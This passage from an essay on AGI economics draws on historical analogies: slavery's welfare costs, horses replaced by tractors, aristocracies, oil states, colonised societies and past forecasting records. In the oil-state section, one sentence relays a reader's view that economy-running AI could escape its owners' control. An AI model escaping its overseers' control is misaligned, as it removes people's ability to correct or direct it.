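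They estimate this hidden cost in three ways. The first uses the wages planters offered after the war to get people to return to gang labour, about 2.5 times the $40 a year that free farm labour earned. The second adds payment for the rest of the day, because an enslaved person was never off duty. The third uses the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. If someone accepts a one percentage point higher chance of death each year for extra pay worth 1.5 years' income, economists value that person's life at 150 years' income. For someone who earns $40 a year, that is $6,000, or $420 a year at 7% interest.

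| Method | Cost to each enslaved person per year | Gain from ending slavery, per person | Total gain as a share of US output in 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay for gang labour | $100 | $40 | 4% |
| Adding the rest of the day | $180 | $120 | 12% |
| Value people place on their lives | $420 | $360 | 35% |

By these estimates, emancipation was worth between 7 and 60 years of technological progress at the pace of the time. Even the lowest estimate, which counts only the strain of the fieldwork, exceeds Fogel's estimate of what the railways added. Hornbeck and Logan call emancipation by far the largest one-year gain in the country's history, although measured output fell. The size of the gain is very uncertain because the highest estimate treats enslavement as equivalent to losing one's life. Hornbeck and Logan defend this with testimony from people who said they would rather die than return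 to slavery.

Economists also reached opposite conclusions about the same plantations by comparing what enslaved people received with different totals. Fogel and Engerman calculated that enslaved people received 90% of what they produced. Chicago Booth's *Emancipation May Have Generated the Largest Economic Gains in US History* reports Hornbeck and Logan's alternative estimate that enslaved people received only 7% of what slavery cost them.

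This way of counting would apply to AI workers if they could suffer. An AI system with no experiences costs the economy only what its owner pays to run it. If some systems had experiences, output could grow quickly while their suffering grew even faster, and the usual statistics would show a boom. Caplan's cheerful view of enslaved ems therefore depends on his doubt that they would be conscious.

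### The American economy without slavery

Hornbeck and Logan assume that output fell when slavery ended. Allen, Chen and Naidu (2025), in *The Economic Geography of American Slavery*, find that it could have risen. They built a model of the American economy in 1860, county by county, with farming, manufacturing and services. Free workers in the model choose where to live, what to do and how hard to work. Owners make those choices for enslaved workers, to maximize profit. Allen and colleagues set up the model to match the 1860 census and then removed slavery in stages:

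| Stage | Yearly pay that would make an enslaved person equally well off under slavery | Change in total output since 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery as it was | $61 | – |
| Owners can't force extra work | $281 | −0.9% |
| Workers also keep all they earn | $507 | +6.5% |
| Workers also choose their job and home, but only in the South | $603 | −2.9% |
| Workers can also move to the North | $788 | +9.1% |

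In the last row, the paper's main result, ending slavery raises output by 9.1% and the welfare of the enslaved by about 1,200%, while slaveholders' profits disappear. The 1,200% is a lower bound because it leaves out violence and humiliation. Allen and colleagues estimate that owners forced people to do 37% more work than they would have chosen for full pay. In the model, people who keep their earnings choose to work more than they would for slave rations, so output rises in the third row. It falls in the fourth because people leave places that were profitable for owners but miserable to live in, such as cotton counties with malaria. The North was more pleasant and more productive, so output rises again once they can move there.

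The real South did much worse, with output per person still almost 20% below the prewar level in 1880. Wartime destruction explains only part of this. Freed people, especially women, children and the old, also worked less in the fields, and violence and hostile laws made it hard for them to move. The fourth row of the table is probably closer than the last to what happened at first, and the 9.1% is what freedom of movement could have added.

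The welfare figure depends on how much owners took. Allen and colleagues estimate that owners kept 82% of what enslaved workers produced and spent 18% on their upkeep. They base this on records of army forts, which paid owners 18% less for an enslaved worker than they paid a free worker doing the same job. They interpret the gap as the cost of the food and lodging that the forts provided. The records cover only 38 forts and few farm jobs. Earlier work by Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch put the owners' share at about half, but owners took a very large part of the income by either estimate.

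In the model, workers who were already free become 0.7% worse off, because freed people compete with them in the most attractive places and trades. This is weak evidence about how AI would affect wages. Enslaved people were 13% of the population, and freeing them didn't change their number. AI workers could outnumber human workers many times over, and no law would confine them to particular places or trades.

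### Wages and land at the border

How free workers fared alongside enslaved ones is easiest to see at the border between the free and slave states. Much of it followed the Ohio River, with similar soil and climate on both banks. Bleakley and Rhode (2024), in *The Economic Effects of American Slavery*, used the 1860 census to compare counties on both sides. On the slave side, farms were worth about 55% less per acre, the countryside had about half as many people, and free workers' wages were about 10% higher.

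Land on the slave side should have been worth more, because its owners had every option that Northern farmers had and could use forced labour as well. Higher wages and cheaper land should also have attracted settlers from across the river, but most stayed on the free side. Bleakley and Rhode conclude that free people disliked living in a slave society so much that employers had to pay them extra. Labour was a much larger part of farm costs than land, so a 10% rise in wages could by itself cut land values by about a quarter. Less investment in buildings and cleared fields explains much of the remaining gap, and lower farm productivity explains little.

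Settlers who had travelled far to reach the border showed the same preference. In the border counties, the free side was home to 69% of those born further north, 58% of immigrants, and 59% of those born further south, who were familiar with slavery.

Other researchers dispute these findings. *P-Values on the Free-Slave State Border* (Francis, 2024), a critique of Bleakley and Rhode, concludes that the evidence doesn't show that slavery held back American capitalism. *Did Slavery Impede the Growth of American Capitalism?* reports that farm values in the slave states fell relative to the national average after abolition, and argues that slavery supplied cheap labour in places where white Americans preferred not to settle. The fall suggests that forced labour had been valuable to landowners, which few economists now doubt, although the war also did damage. It doesn't measure the harm the work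 did to enslaved people.

Wages were higher on the slave side of the border because free workers stayed away, so the border evidence can't show that owned workers raise other people's pay. People who disliked living in an economy run by AI might have no other kind of economy to move to.

### Ownership, growth and political power

The comparison holds better on some of the five tests than on others. It fails most clearly on the supply of workers, because slaveholders couldn't increase it quickly even when the price of enslaved people doubled in the 1850s. The cost of keeping a worker also differs, because enslaved people had to eat and owners could cut that cost only by making them suffer. Labour was the scarce input in the South, but copying AI workers would make it plentiful.

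The plantations are also a poor test of whether more workers produce more ideas. Owners wanted field hands, and Southern laws that made it hard to free enslaved people also discouraged them from acquiring skills. Cotton pickers became about four times as productive between 1801 and 1862, but Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute this mainly to new varieties of cotton. The slave economy didn't grow unusually fast. According to slides by Bleakley and Rhode (2025), the slave region's share of the American population fell from 50% in 1790 to 38% in 1860. Bleakley and Rhode (2023) note that by then the South had less than half the North's output per square mile. Enslaved workers couldn't multiply quickly and had no chance to do research, so their history can't show what millions of AI researchers would do.

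The record is much more informative about who receives the income. Owners took between half and four-fifths of what enslaved people produced, and skill raised an enslaved worker's price more than it raised the worker's pay.

Slaveholders also used their income and numbers to control state governments. The people they owned had a market value of between $2.7 billion and $3.7 billion in 1860, when the country's annual output was about $4.2 billion. State governments protected that wealth at other people's expense. Most able-bodied white men, including those who owned no slaves, had to serve on patrols that hunted for runaways, which Hummel estimates cost them at least $4.5 million a year. Southern states also restricted abolitionist writing. Planters had little interest in paying for schools that their own children didn't use, and the density of schools on the slave side of the border was about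 half that on the free side.

Laws against freeing enslaved people show how owners' collective interests can block a bargain that would benefit the individuals involved. A skilled person could often earn more when free and was willing to pay for freedom, so both they and their owner could have gained from a sale. But free Black communities made it easier for enslaved people to escape or resist, and by the Civil War seven states had banned owners from freeing anyone without the legislature's approval.

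AI owners might seek political protection for similar reasons, but they would probably protect something different. A slaveholder's fortune was in the people he enslaved, and abolition would wipe it out. If an AI worker costs 50 to copy, as in the price example, a company has little to lose on any one copy. It would gain much more from rules that stopped rivals from copying its best system or limited who could build chips and power stations. Such rules would keep AI workers scarce and preserve the surplus of 80 a year, which competition would otherwise cut to 5.

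## What became of those who lost their economic role?

Slaveholders lived off other people's work, so they had to keep those people alive and working. The owners of an AGI economy might not need most people. Forecasters who worry about this draw on four smaller reference classes: working horses, Europe's landed aristocracies, the citizens of oil states and the indigenous societies that Europeans colonised. None closely matches a whole population that machines can replace, but they show how well property, political power and skills protected those who had them, and what happened to those who had none.

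### Horses

Demand for horses' work grew during the first century of industry. Trains ruined the long-distance coach trade, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought far more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses carried them the rest of the way. *Learning more from horse employment history* reports that the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

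The petrol engine eventually took over nearly all of these jobs. According to Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, the United States had 3.45 million horses off the farm in 1910 and only 380,000 by 1925, as cars and lorries replaced them. Farms had 26.7 million horses and mules at the peak in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960, when they had more than 4.5 million tractors. Many farmers kept horses for jobs that early tractors did badly, such as hauling and weeding between rows of growing crops, until better designs took over those jobs too:

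| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

Comparative advantage didn't save the horse, because a horse costs money to keep. In an example from *Learning more from horse employment history*, a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles (five tons for one mile, say), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up ten ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only five. A farmer with one of each should therefore plough with the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles.

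The horse's day is worth whatever those ten ton-miles earn. Suppose hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile and the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep. The horse brings in $1 a day, so the farmer keeps it. If cheap lorries push the rate down to 5 cents, the horse brings in only 50 cents, and the farmer loses 10 cents a day by keeping it, even though it still has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Tractors made horses cheaper to feed by freeing cropland. A mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres, and in 1915 the country used 93 million acres of cropland to feed its horses and mules. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. But horses also needed stables, vets and the farmer's time, which tractors didn't make cheaper. The essay tentatively suggests that these other costs explain why horses' earnings fell below their upkeep. It concedes that this weakens the comparison with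 people, because AGI could cut the cost of housing and medical care as well as food.

Breeders cut back long before the horses disappeared. The real price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and a colt still cost money to raise. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10% fall in the price of a horse relative to the cost of raising one reduced the number of colts relative to the herd by about 7–9%. By the mid-1920s the main breeding states were typically licensing less than a third as many stallions as a decade earlier, although tractors still supplied less than 40% of farm pulling power. Farmers sent few of the older animals to slaughter. Most kept working or lived out their lives on the farm, and farmers did not replace them. If people followed the same pattern, the first sign would be a fall in training, years before most jobs disappeared.

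### Why people might do better than horses

The tractor displaced people too. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it was saving the work of at least 1.7 million farm workers a year. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* reports that farming's share of American jobs fell from 20% to 6% between 1930 and 1960. But unlike horses, farm workers and their children could take jobs in factories, shops and offices.

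In *What about the horses*, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that this flexibility will protect people again. He thinks engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, which left horses nothing to specialise in, whereas AI's lead over people varies widely between tasks. People can also use new technology to produce more, but a horse can't drive a tractor. Readers replied that engines weren't uniformly better, since a horse can find its own food, heal its own injuries and avoid obstacles without a driver. Engines replaced horses anyway, because manufacturers could build another engine wherever engines had even a slight advantage. AGI would also weaken Tabarrok's point about technology, because the new machines wouldn't need people to operate them.

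A reader of Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007), which discusses Gregory Clark's account of the unemployed horses, pointed out another difference, that horses don't protest when their owners sell them to the glue factory. People can protest, vote and own property. The economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (quoted in DeLong's *Must-Read*, 2015), expect people to vote for policies that spare them the horse's fate. They also count owning property as an advantage, but admit that the ownership of capital has always been very unequal and has recently become more so.

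Horses also offer a rough test of Tabarrok's point that customers will pay for work done by a person, because some riders want a horse rather than a machine. A 1999 survey counted 5.3 million horses and similar animals in the United States, almost all kept for recreation, which is about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918. The share of people who keep work this way could be much higher, because people may value each other's company far more than they value riding, and an AGI economy would have much more money to spend. But this kind of demand would have to employ most adults to replace today's jobs.

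### Landed aristocracies

The AI researcher Beren Millidge accepts that people who own enough capital don't need a job, but he doubts that owning today's capital would keep humanity in control of an AI economy, because owning land didn't keep aristocracies in control of an industrial one. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class in most societies owned the land, which was nearly all the capital, and ran the government. Within 100 to 200 years, aristocracies had become at best a minor force, even though factories and railways needed enormous investment, which should have put the people who already had capital in the best position to profit.

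Millidge attributes landlords' decline partly to how little they knew about the new economy. A field's harvest was predictable and every farmer needed land, so a landlord could charge a tenant nearly everything he produced beyond what he needed to live on. A mill earned far more per acre than a farm, but only its owner knew how much a site was worth to him. Landlords also competed with each other for tenants, so the mill owner paid roughly the going rent and kept the rest of his profit.

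Landlords could have bought into industry, but much of the growth came from new firms that began with a small loan and expanded out of their own profits, so outsiders had few chances to invest. Millidge expects the same of AI, since even a fund that holds every listed company misses most start-ups. Shareholders also know much less about a company than its managers do, so they may have little control over what they own.

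He adds that if the old owners lose even a small part of each year's new wealth to outsiders, their share of the total keeps shrinking. Suppose they start with everything, and their wealth grows by 50% each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings they are 58 times as rich but own only 5.6% of the total. That would take 350 years if the economy grew at 2% a year, and 26 years at 30%. Millidge argues that losing just 1% would have the same effect in the end. But the owners' wealth would then grow by 99% with each doubling, so they would still own 95% of the total after ten doublings, and half after about 138. The argument therefore depends on the loss being large, as Millidge thinks it was during industrialisation.

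British landlords' share of national income shrank during industrialisation while profits grew. Millidge expects people's share of the economy to shrink in the same way, towards zero, although they could become much richer than they are today.

The comparison is weaker on who would replace the old owners. Aristocrats lost ground to industrialists, who could legally own mills and sign contracts. Under today's laws AI systems can't own property, so the new fortunes would go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. That could leave most people with very little of the world's wealth, but some humans would still control it. Millidge worries mainly about independent AI agents that earn and invest for themselves, although he accepts that companies have little reason to build them when they could build obedient ones. He also expects people to keep political power longer than economic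 power, and to receive part of the surplus through the welfare state. They would receive it only if governments that no longer need their labour still choose to support them.

### Citizens of oil states

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. In Qatar and other Gulf monarchies, oil and gas revenue pays for citizens' public services and often for their jobs, while migrants do most of the manual work. An AGI economy could work similarly, with taxes on AI companies in place of oil and gas revenue and AI systems in place of migrants.

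Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine think such generosity would be the exception. At the end of 2024, Laine published an essay arguing that replacing workers with AI will weaken society's reasons to care about people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago named the idea and compared it to the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Their longer essay series, also titled *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), sets out the full argument.

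Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons. Healthy and educated people produce more, which raises taxes and profits, and angry people can remove a government. A ruler who sells oil gets paid whether or not the country's children can read, so he gains little by building schools. If governments received most of their money from AI companies, they would have the same incentives. Drago and Laine use this argument to answer the claim that demand for human workers will protect jobs. Parents may well want a human teacher, but someone also has to fund the school.

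They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and someone has to pump it. AI keeps improving and could eventually run itself. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) adds that governments might find the new wealth hard to tax. A family that owns a car factory pays tax on its profits and on its workers' wages. If the family used the factory to make robots that grew its food and cleaned its house, it could live in luxury while buying and selling little, which would leave few transactions to tax.

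Drago and Laine's own figures don't support a simple version of the curse. They put corporate taxes at 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and they expect AI to push that share towards the levels of resource-dependent states. Resources provide about 30% of government revenue in Norway, about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Although Norway and Congo depend on resource revenue to about the same degree, Norway has a national fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, while about 73.5% of Congolese people live on less than $2.15 a day. Norway also earns far more from its resources per person, so the comparison isn't a fair test of its government's choices.

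Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better pair, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler from the 1970s onwards. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

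Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear for their power, and that most Gulf monarchies built welfare states because their rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a ruler can withdraw benefits once the threat has passed. AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could also make revolts much easier to prevent.

They are more hopeful about Norway, which was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. This is a good reason to expect less neglect in democracies that develop AGI, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because oil never made Norwegian workers unnecessary, and their government still relied on them for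 most of its revenue.

The comparison also breaks down because oil states sell to people abroad with wages to spend, who would lose their incomes too if AGI replaced workers everywhere. Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and the very rich could trade with one another in land, energy, robots and computing power, so the economy could keep growing without ordinary consumers.

Readers of *The Intelligence Curse* raised other objections online. One doubted the standard account of the resource curse. Another argued that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape its owners' control, in which case the owners' incentives would matter much less.

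### Colonised indigenous societies

Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome, in which most people become poor and elites have no reason to help them, is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He calls this outcome a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic. He considers the Industrial Revolution a poor guide to it because displaced manual workers could move to jobs that required more thinking.

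Colonial governments took land and children from these societies and attacked their religious ceremonies, hunting and fishing, and political institutions. Young people lost the adults who would have taught them how to live and work, and addiction and other social problems spread. Many people could neither join the new economy nor keep up the old one.

Carvalho thinks AI could cause a similar loss of skills without anyone intending it. He gives the example of AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that first performed like the median entrant in programming competitions and, in a later version, beat 85% of entrants. A student who sees this has less reason to learn programming. If enough students decide not to learn it, the next generation will be worse at programming, and the same system might beat 95% of them without having improved. Employers would then automate more programming, which would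 discourage more students from learning it.

Similar losses could spread between skills and between people. A researcher who never learned the basic techniques may be unable to judge new ideas, even if AI can do the technical work. Children learn punctuality and persistence partly by watching adults, so those who grow up where few people work may pick up less of either. In each case, people become less productive, which gives firms more reason to replace them. Students in this account do not learn skills they expect to be unprofitable, much as horse breeders in the 1920s stopped raising colts once they no longer expected a profit.

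The comparison leaves out the main cause of the original disaster. Colonisers took land by force and broke up families, and in many places epidemics killed a large part of the population. A student who gives up programming loses a career, but she still has her family, her legal rights and whatever property she owns. The precedent is therefore evidence that a society can lose its skills quickly when its institutions collapse, but it is weaker evidence that competition from machines would cause that collapse.

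Evidence from the board game Go is mixed. The champion Lee Sedol lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and announced his retirement in 2019, saying that even the best human faced "an entity that cannot be defeated." But other players studied AlphaGo's moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human player beat a leading Go program by exploiting its weaknesses.

### Ownership and political power

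Total output had little to do with how any of these groups fared. American farms had more than 4.5 times as much pulling power in 1960 as in 1910, but horses gained nothing because their owners decided whether to keep them. Britain's landlords still owned their land as the economy grew, but they lost their dominance because industry made land less important. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, but their rulers shared it very differently. Colonised peoples lost their land and their right to govern themselves, so they had little claim on the wealth that others produced from that land.

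The same would probably apply to people after AGI. After ten years of 30% annual growth, giving everyone today's average income would cost only about 7% of output if the population stayed the same, but somebody would still have to decide to do it. A Norwegian who lost her job to AI would have a vote and, through the state, a stake in the national fund. Someone with no property and no political voice would have to rely on charity or on customers who still wanted a human to do the work.

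## How accurate were forecasts from historical patterns?

Forecasters have been extending historical patterns into the future for more than two centuries, and many of the dates they forecast have now passed. One of these was 13 November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that world population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They used the same kind of curve as later forecasts of explosive growth, and population kept up with it for more than 30 years.

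### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster's team collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

world population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. Because the exponent is almost 1, population roughly doubles whenever the time left halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next three doublings would take about 34, 17 and 8 years.

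Von Foerster and his colleagues, like Michael Kremer later, thought that a larger population grows faster. Their reason was that people can communicate and cooperate to overcome natural limits. They also calculated that, with the method and the evidence available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

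Von Foerster's 1960 forecast of doomsday on 13 November 2026 had a stated margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointing out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
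| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| Start of 2026 | about 200 billion | about 8.3 billion |

For three decades, people who checked the doomsday forecast found world population running ahead of it. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two such checks from the journal Science, "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found population still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), says the forecast began to fail around 1993, when actual and forecast population were almost equal.

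The formula's failure was visible in growth rates by 1980, but not in population totals until the 1990s. The growth rate in the formula is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which was only 1.5% in 1960. The world was growing faster than that, and by the mid-1970s population was about 13% above the formula. But growth peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, while the rate in the formula kept rising. By 1980 the formula's rate was 2.1% a year and actual growth was about 1.8%.

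Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. *Alle skulle dø i november 2026* (Pedersen, 2026) reports that women now have slightly less than half as many children as in 1960, and that the United Nations expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes how people in many countries now worry about too few births.

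Von Foerster did not expect the forecast to come true. His team wrote that people should hold the population steady with a "peoplo-stat", which meant cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. They mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one proposal. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster used the equation to get attention.

As the date approached, the economist Javier Birchenall reassessed the forecast in Science. Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, replied that Birchenall had missed its tongue-in-cheek side. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that the paper's larger point was that past data can't predict a system that adapts to its own condition. Cohen correctly objects that the equation didn't allow for people choosing smaller families, but the paper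 urged them to do so. The forecast was conditional on the old pattern continuing, and it didn't. The paper probably had little to do with that, since birth rates fell mostly as countries grew richer.

Some professional demographers of the time did worse than the doomsday equation. In 1945, Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis projected that the world would have about 3.3 billion people in 2000. Wyman calculates that population grew three and a half times as fast as they projected. The doomsday equation gave 6.9 billion, much closer to the true figure of 6.1 billion. A 1958 United Nations projection came closer still, at about 6.3 billion. It used birth and death rates in each region, so it could allow for changes in those rates, which the equation could not.

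The doomsday date was also less certain than its margin of error suggested. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a slightly different exponent and a doomsday near 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well. In Victor Yakovenko's 2025 refit, the population curve reaches infinity in 2030.

### Malthus on food and Keynes on leisure

Von Foerster trusted technology to feed everyone, but Thomas Malthus had doubted that food production could keep up with population growth. In 1798 Malthus put Britain's population at 7 million and supposed that, with enough food, it would double every 25 years. He assumed that farmers could add food for at most another 7 million people every 25 years. After a century, unchecked growth would produce 112 million people, but there would be food for only 35 million. Malthus expected hunger, disease and late marriage to hold the population down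 to what the food supply could support, leaving most people poor.

Britain's first census, in 1801, counted 10.5 million people, and the 1901 census counted 37 million. Population had grown about 3.5-fold, while Malthus's own assumption allowed food to grow fivefold, so food per person would have risen even if farming had improved no faster than he supposed. Farming improved faster than that. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* describes an agricultural revolution under way in Europe by the time he died in 1834, and Britain could also pay for imported grain. By Robert Allen's figures, real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900.

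Malthus described thousands of years of history fairly well, but his pattern stopped holding within about 40 years of his writing it down. He and von Foerster both wrongly expected people to keep having more children as their incomes rose, though they made opposite mistakes about technology. English records suggest that income had only a weak effect on births even in the Middle Ages.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), written as the Great Depression began, John Maynard Keynes made one very accurate long-range forecast and one very inaccurate one. The accurate forecast was that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He based this on the record of compound growth. Capital growing 2% a year becomes about seven and a half times as large in a century, and he thought the average standard of living in Europe and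 America had already risen about fourfold in the industrial era.

Keynes forecast in 1930 that income per person would rise four- to eightfold by 2030, which implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. With four years to go, output per person is more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and roughly seven times in the United States. Keynes assumed no important wars and no important rise in population. Both assumptions were badly wrong, but the forecast has held so far because growth had so many sources that even a world war didn't disrupt it for long.

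He also expected people to be so well off that they would work about 15 hours a week. Full-time workers in both countries still work close to 40. Hours had been falling before he wrote, and the eight-hour day was barely ten years old in many countries, but his forecast went far beyond that trend. Unlike his income forecast, which needed only past growth to continue, it depended on his view of what people would want once they were rich. He thought their basic needs were limited and that they would take most of their gains as free time. Instead, they mostly took them as goods and services.

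### The dynamo and the computer

By the late 1980s American firms had spent heavily on computers, but productivity was growing at only about 1.5% a year. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David responded in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) by comparing computers to electric power. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1900 and did not pass half until around 1920.

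Early electric factories usually kept the layout of steam factories, with one large motor turning the shafts and belts that drove every machine. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. David linked about half of the speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s to this change. He concluded that the lack of visible gains from computers in 1990 did not rule out later gains.

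He was right. American productivity growth roughly doubled to nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004. But he had given no date or size, which made the forecast easier to satisfy. He also warned against taking the comparison too literally, and a literal reading would have gotten the timing and duration wrong. If computers in 1990 were where electricity had been in 1900, the boom should have come in the 2010s. It began 15 years earlier and lasted about ten years, and by the 2010s growth was back to roughly 1.5%.

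### Kurzweil's accelerating economy

The inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from decades of exponential growth in computing power. He argued that technology as a whole speeds up because each advance helps to produce the next. He rarely turned this into a forecast for national output, but he did so in the January 2001 version of his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He wrote that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year, that its long-term growth would keep accelerating, and that recessions would be shallow and short.

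*Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, checks this forecast against the data. From 2002 to 2024, growth averaged a little over 2% and exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came about seven years after the essay.

In a 2024 book, Kurzweil explained the gap by arguing that official statistics leave out most of what information technology gives people. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963 and counted fully towards output, while a modern phone that is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful adds only a few hundred dollars. He estimated that Americans get benefits worth over $1 trillion a year from social media, compared with the $36 billion of advertising revenue that entered the statistics.

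The point is reasonable, but the missing amount is too small to make the forecast accurate. One trillion dollars was about 5% of American output in 2019, and counting it would have added roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth since 2001. For growth to have reached even 3.5% a year, the statistics would have had to miss more than $5 trillion of output in 2019. Free maps, music and video would add to Kurzweil's figure, but to make up the difference they would have to be worth several times as much as social media. And as FAI points out, value that never passes through a market can't be taxed, so it wouldn't help governments pay their debts as growth in market output would.

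Some of Kurzweil's admirers have made bolder forecasts that are not yet resolved. Elon Musk predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said that triple-digit growth was possible within about five years. An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon guessed that American growth would pass 5% in 2027. To see what would be evidence that the economy had changed course, FAI fitted a simple statistical model to quarterly growth since the end of 2020 and calculated the range that should contain 99% of future results. One quarter of 10% growth would be well outside that range, but 5% growth would be within it, so Roon could be right even if the economy had not changed course.

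### Recent forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Company leaders were usually slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

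Forecasts were far too low for revenue as well as ability. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In March 2025, Todd forecast that if trends continued, AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

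Forecasts over a shorter period were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, and on a test of hacking skills forecasters were 20 points too low. The median forecasts that Epoch AI singles out as wrong were still all too low. Todd's 32% forecast was already out of date a year before its deadline.

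Forecasts of steady national growth have held up so far. American output growth has stayed within its usual range even though AI has improved faster than almost anyone expected, because AI companies are still small relative to the whole economy. Revenue of $100 billion equals about 0.3% of American annual output, so doubling it would add only about another 0.3%. Forecasts of AI progress and output growth therefore need separate scores, since a forecaster can be badly wrong about one and right about the other.

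Superforecasters' errors somewhat weaken their long-run growth forecasts. If they underestimate the chance of rapid AI progress, their overall forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues is too low even by their own reasoning. Correcting this would raise the forecast modestly, because they expected growth of only 4% even if progress is rapid. The larger disagreement is about how advanced AI would affect growth, and Todd's scores can't settle that.

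### Does forecasting by analogy work?

Researchers have tested analogies more carefully on smaller problems. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover. The experts knew the possible outcomes but not which one had occurred. Those using unaided judgement picked the right outcome 32% of the time, little better than chance.

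Other experts listed as many similar past conflicts as possible, rated how similar each was, and matched each one's result to a possible outcome of the new conflict. An administrator then worked out the forecast from these answers, so the experts couldn't adjust it to fit a hunch. This raised accuracy to 46%. Accuracy was 60% among experts who came up with at least two analogies and had personal experience of the closest one. Collaborating with other people did not help.

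Green and Armstrong also tested a version of the outside view by asking people with no expertise to imagine 100 similar situations and estimate how many would have each outcome. These forecasts were no more accurate than simple guesses at the most likely outcome, which suggests that base rates people make up are of little use.

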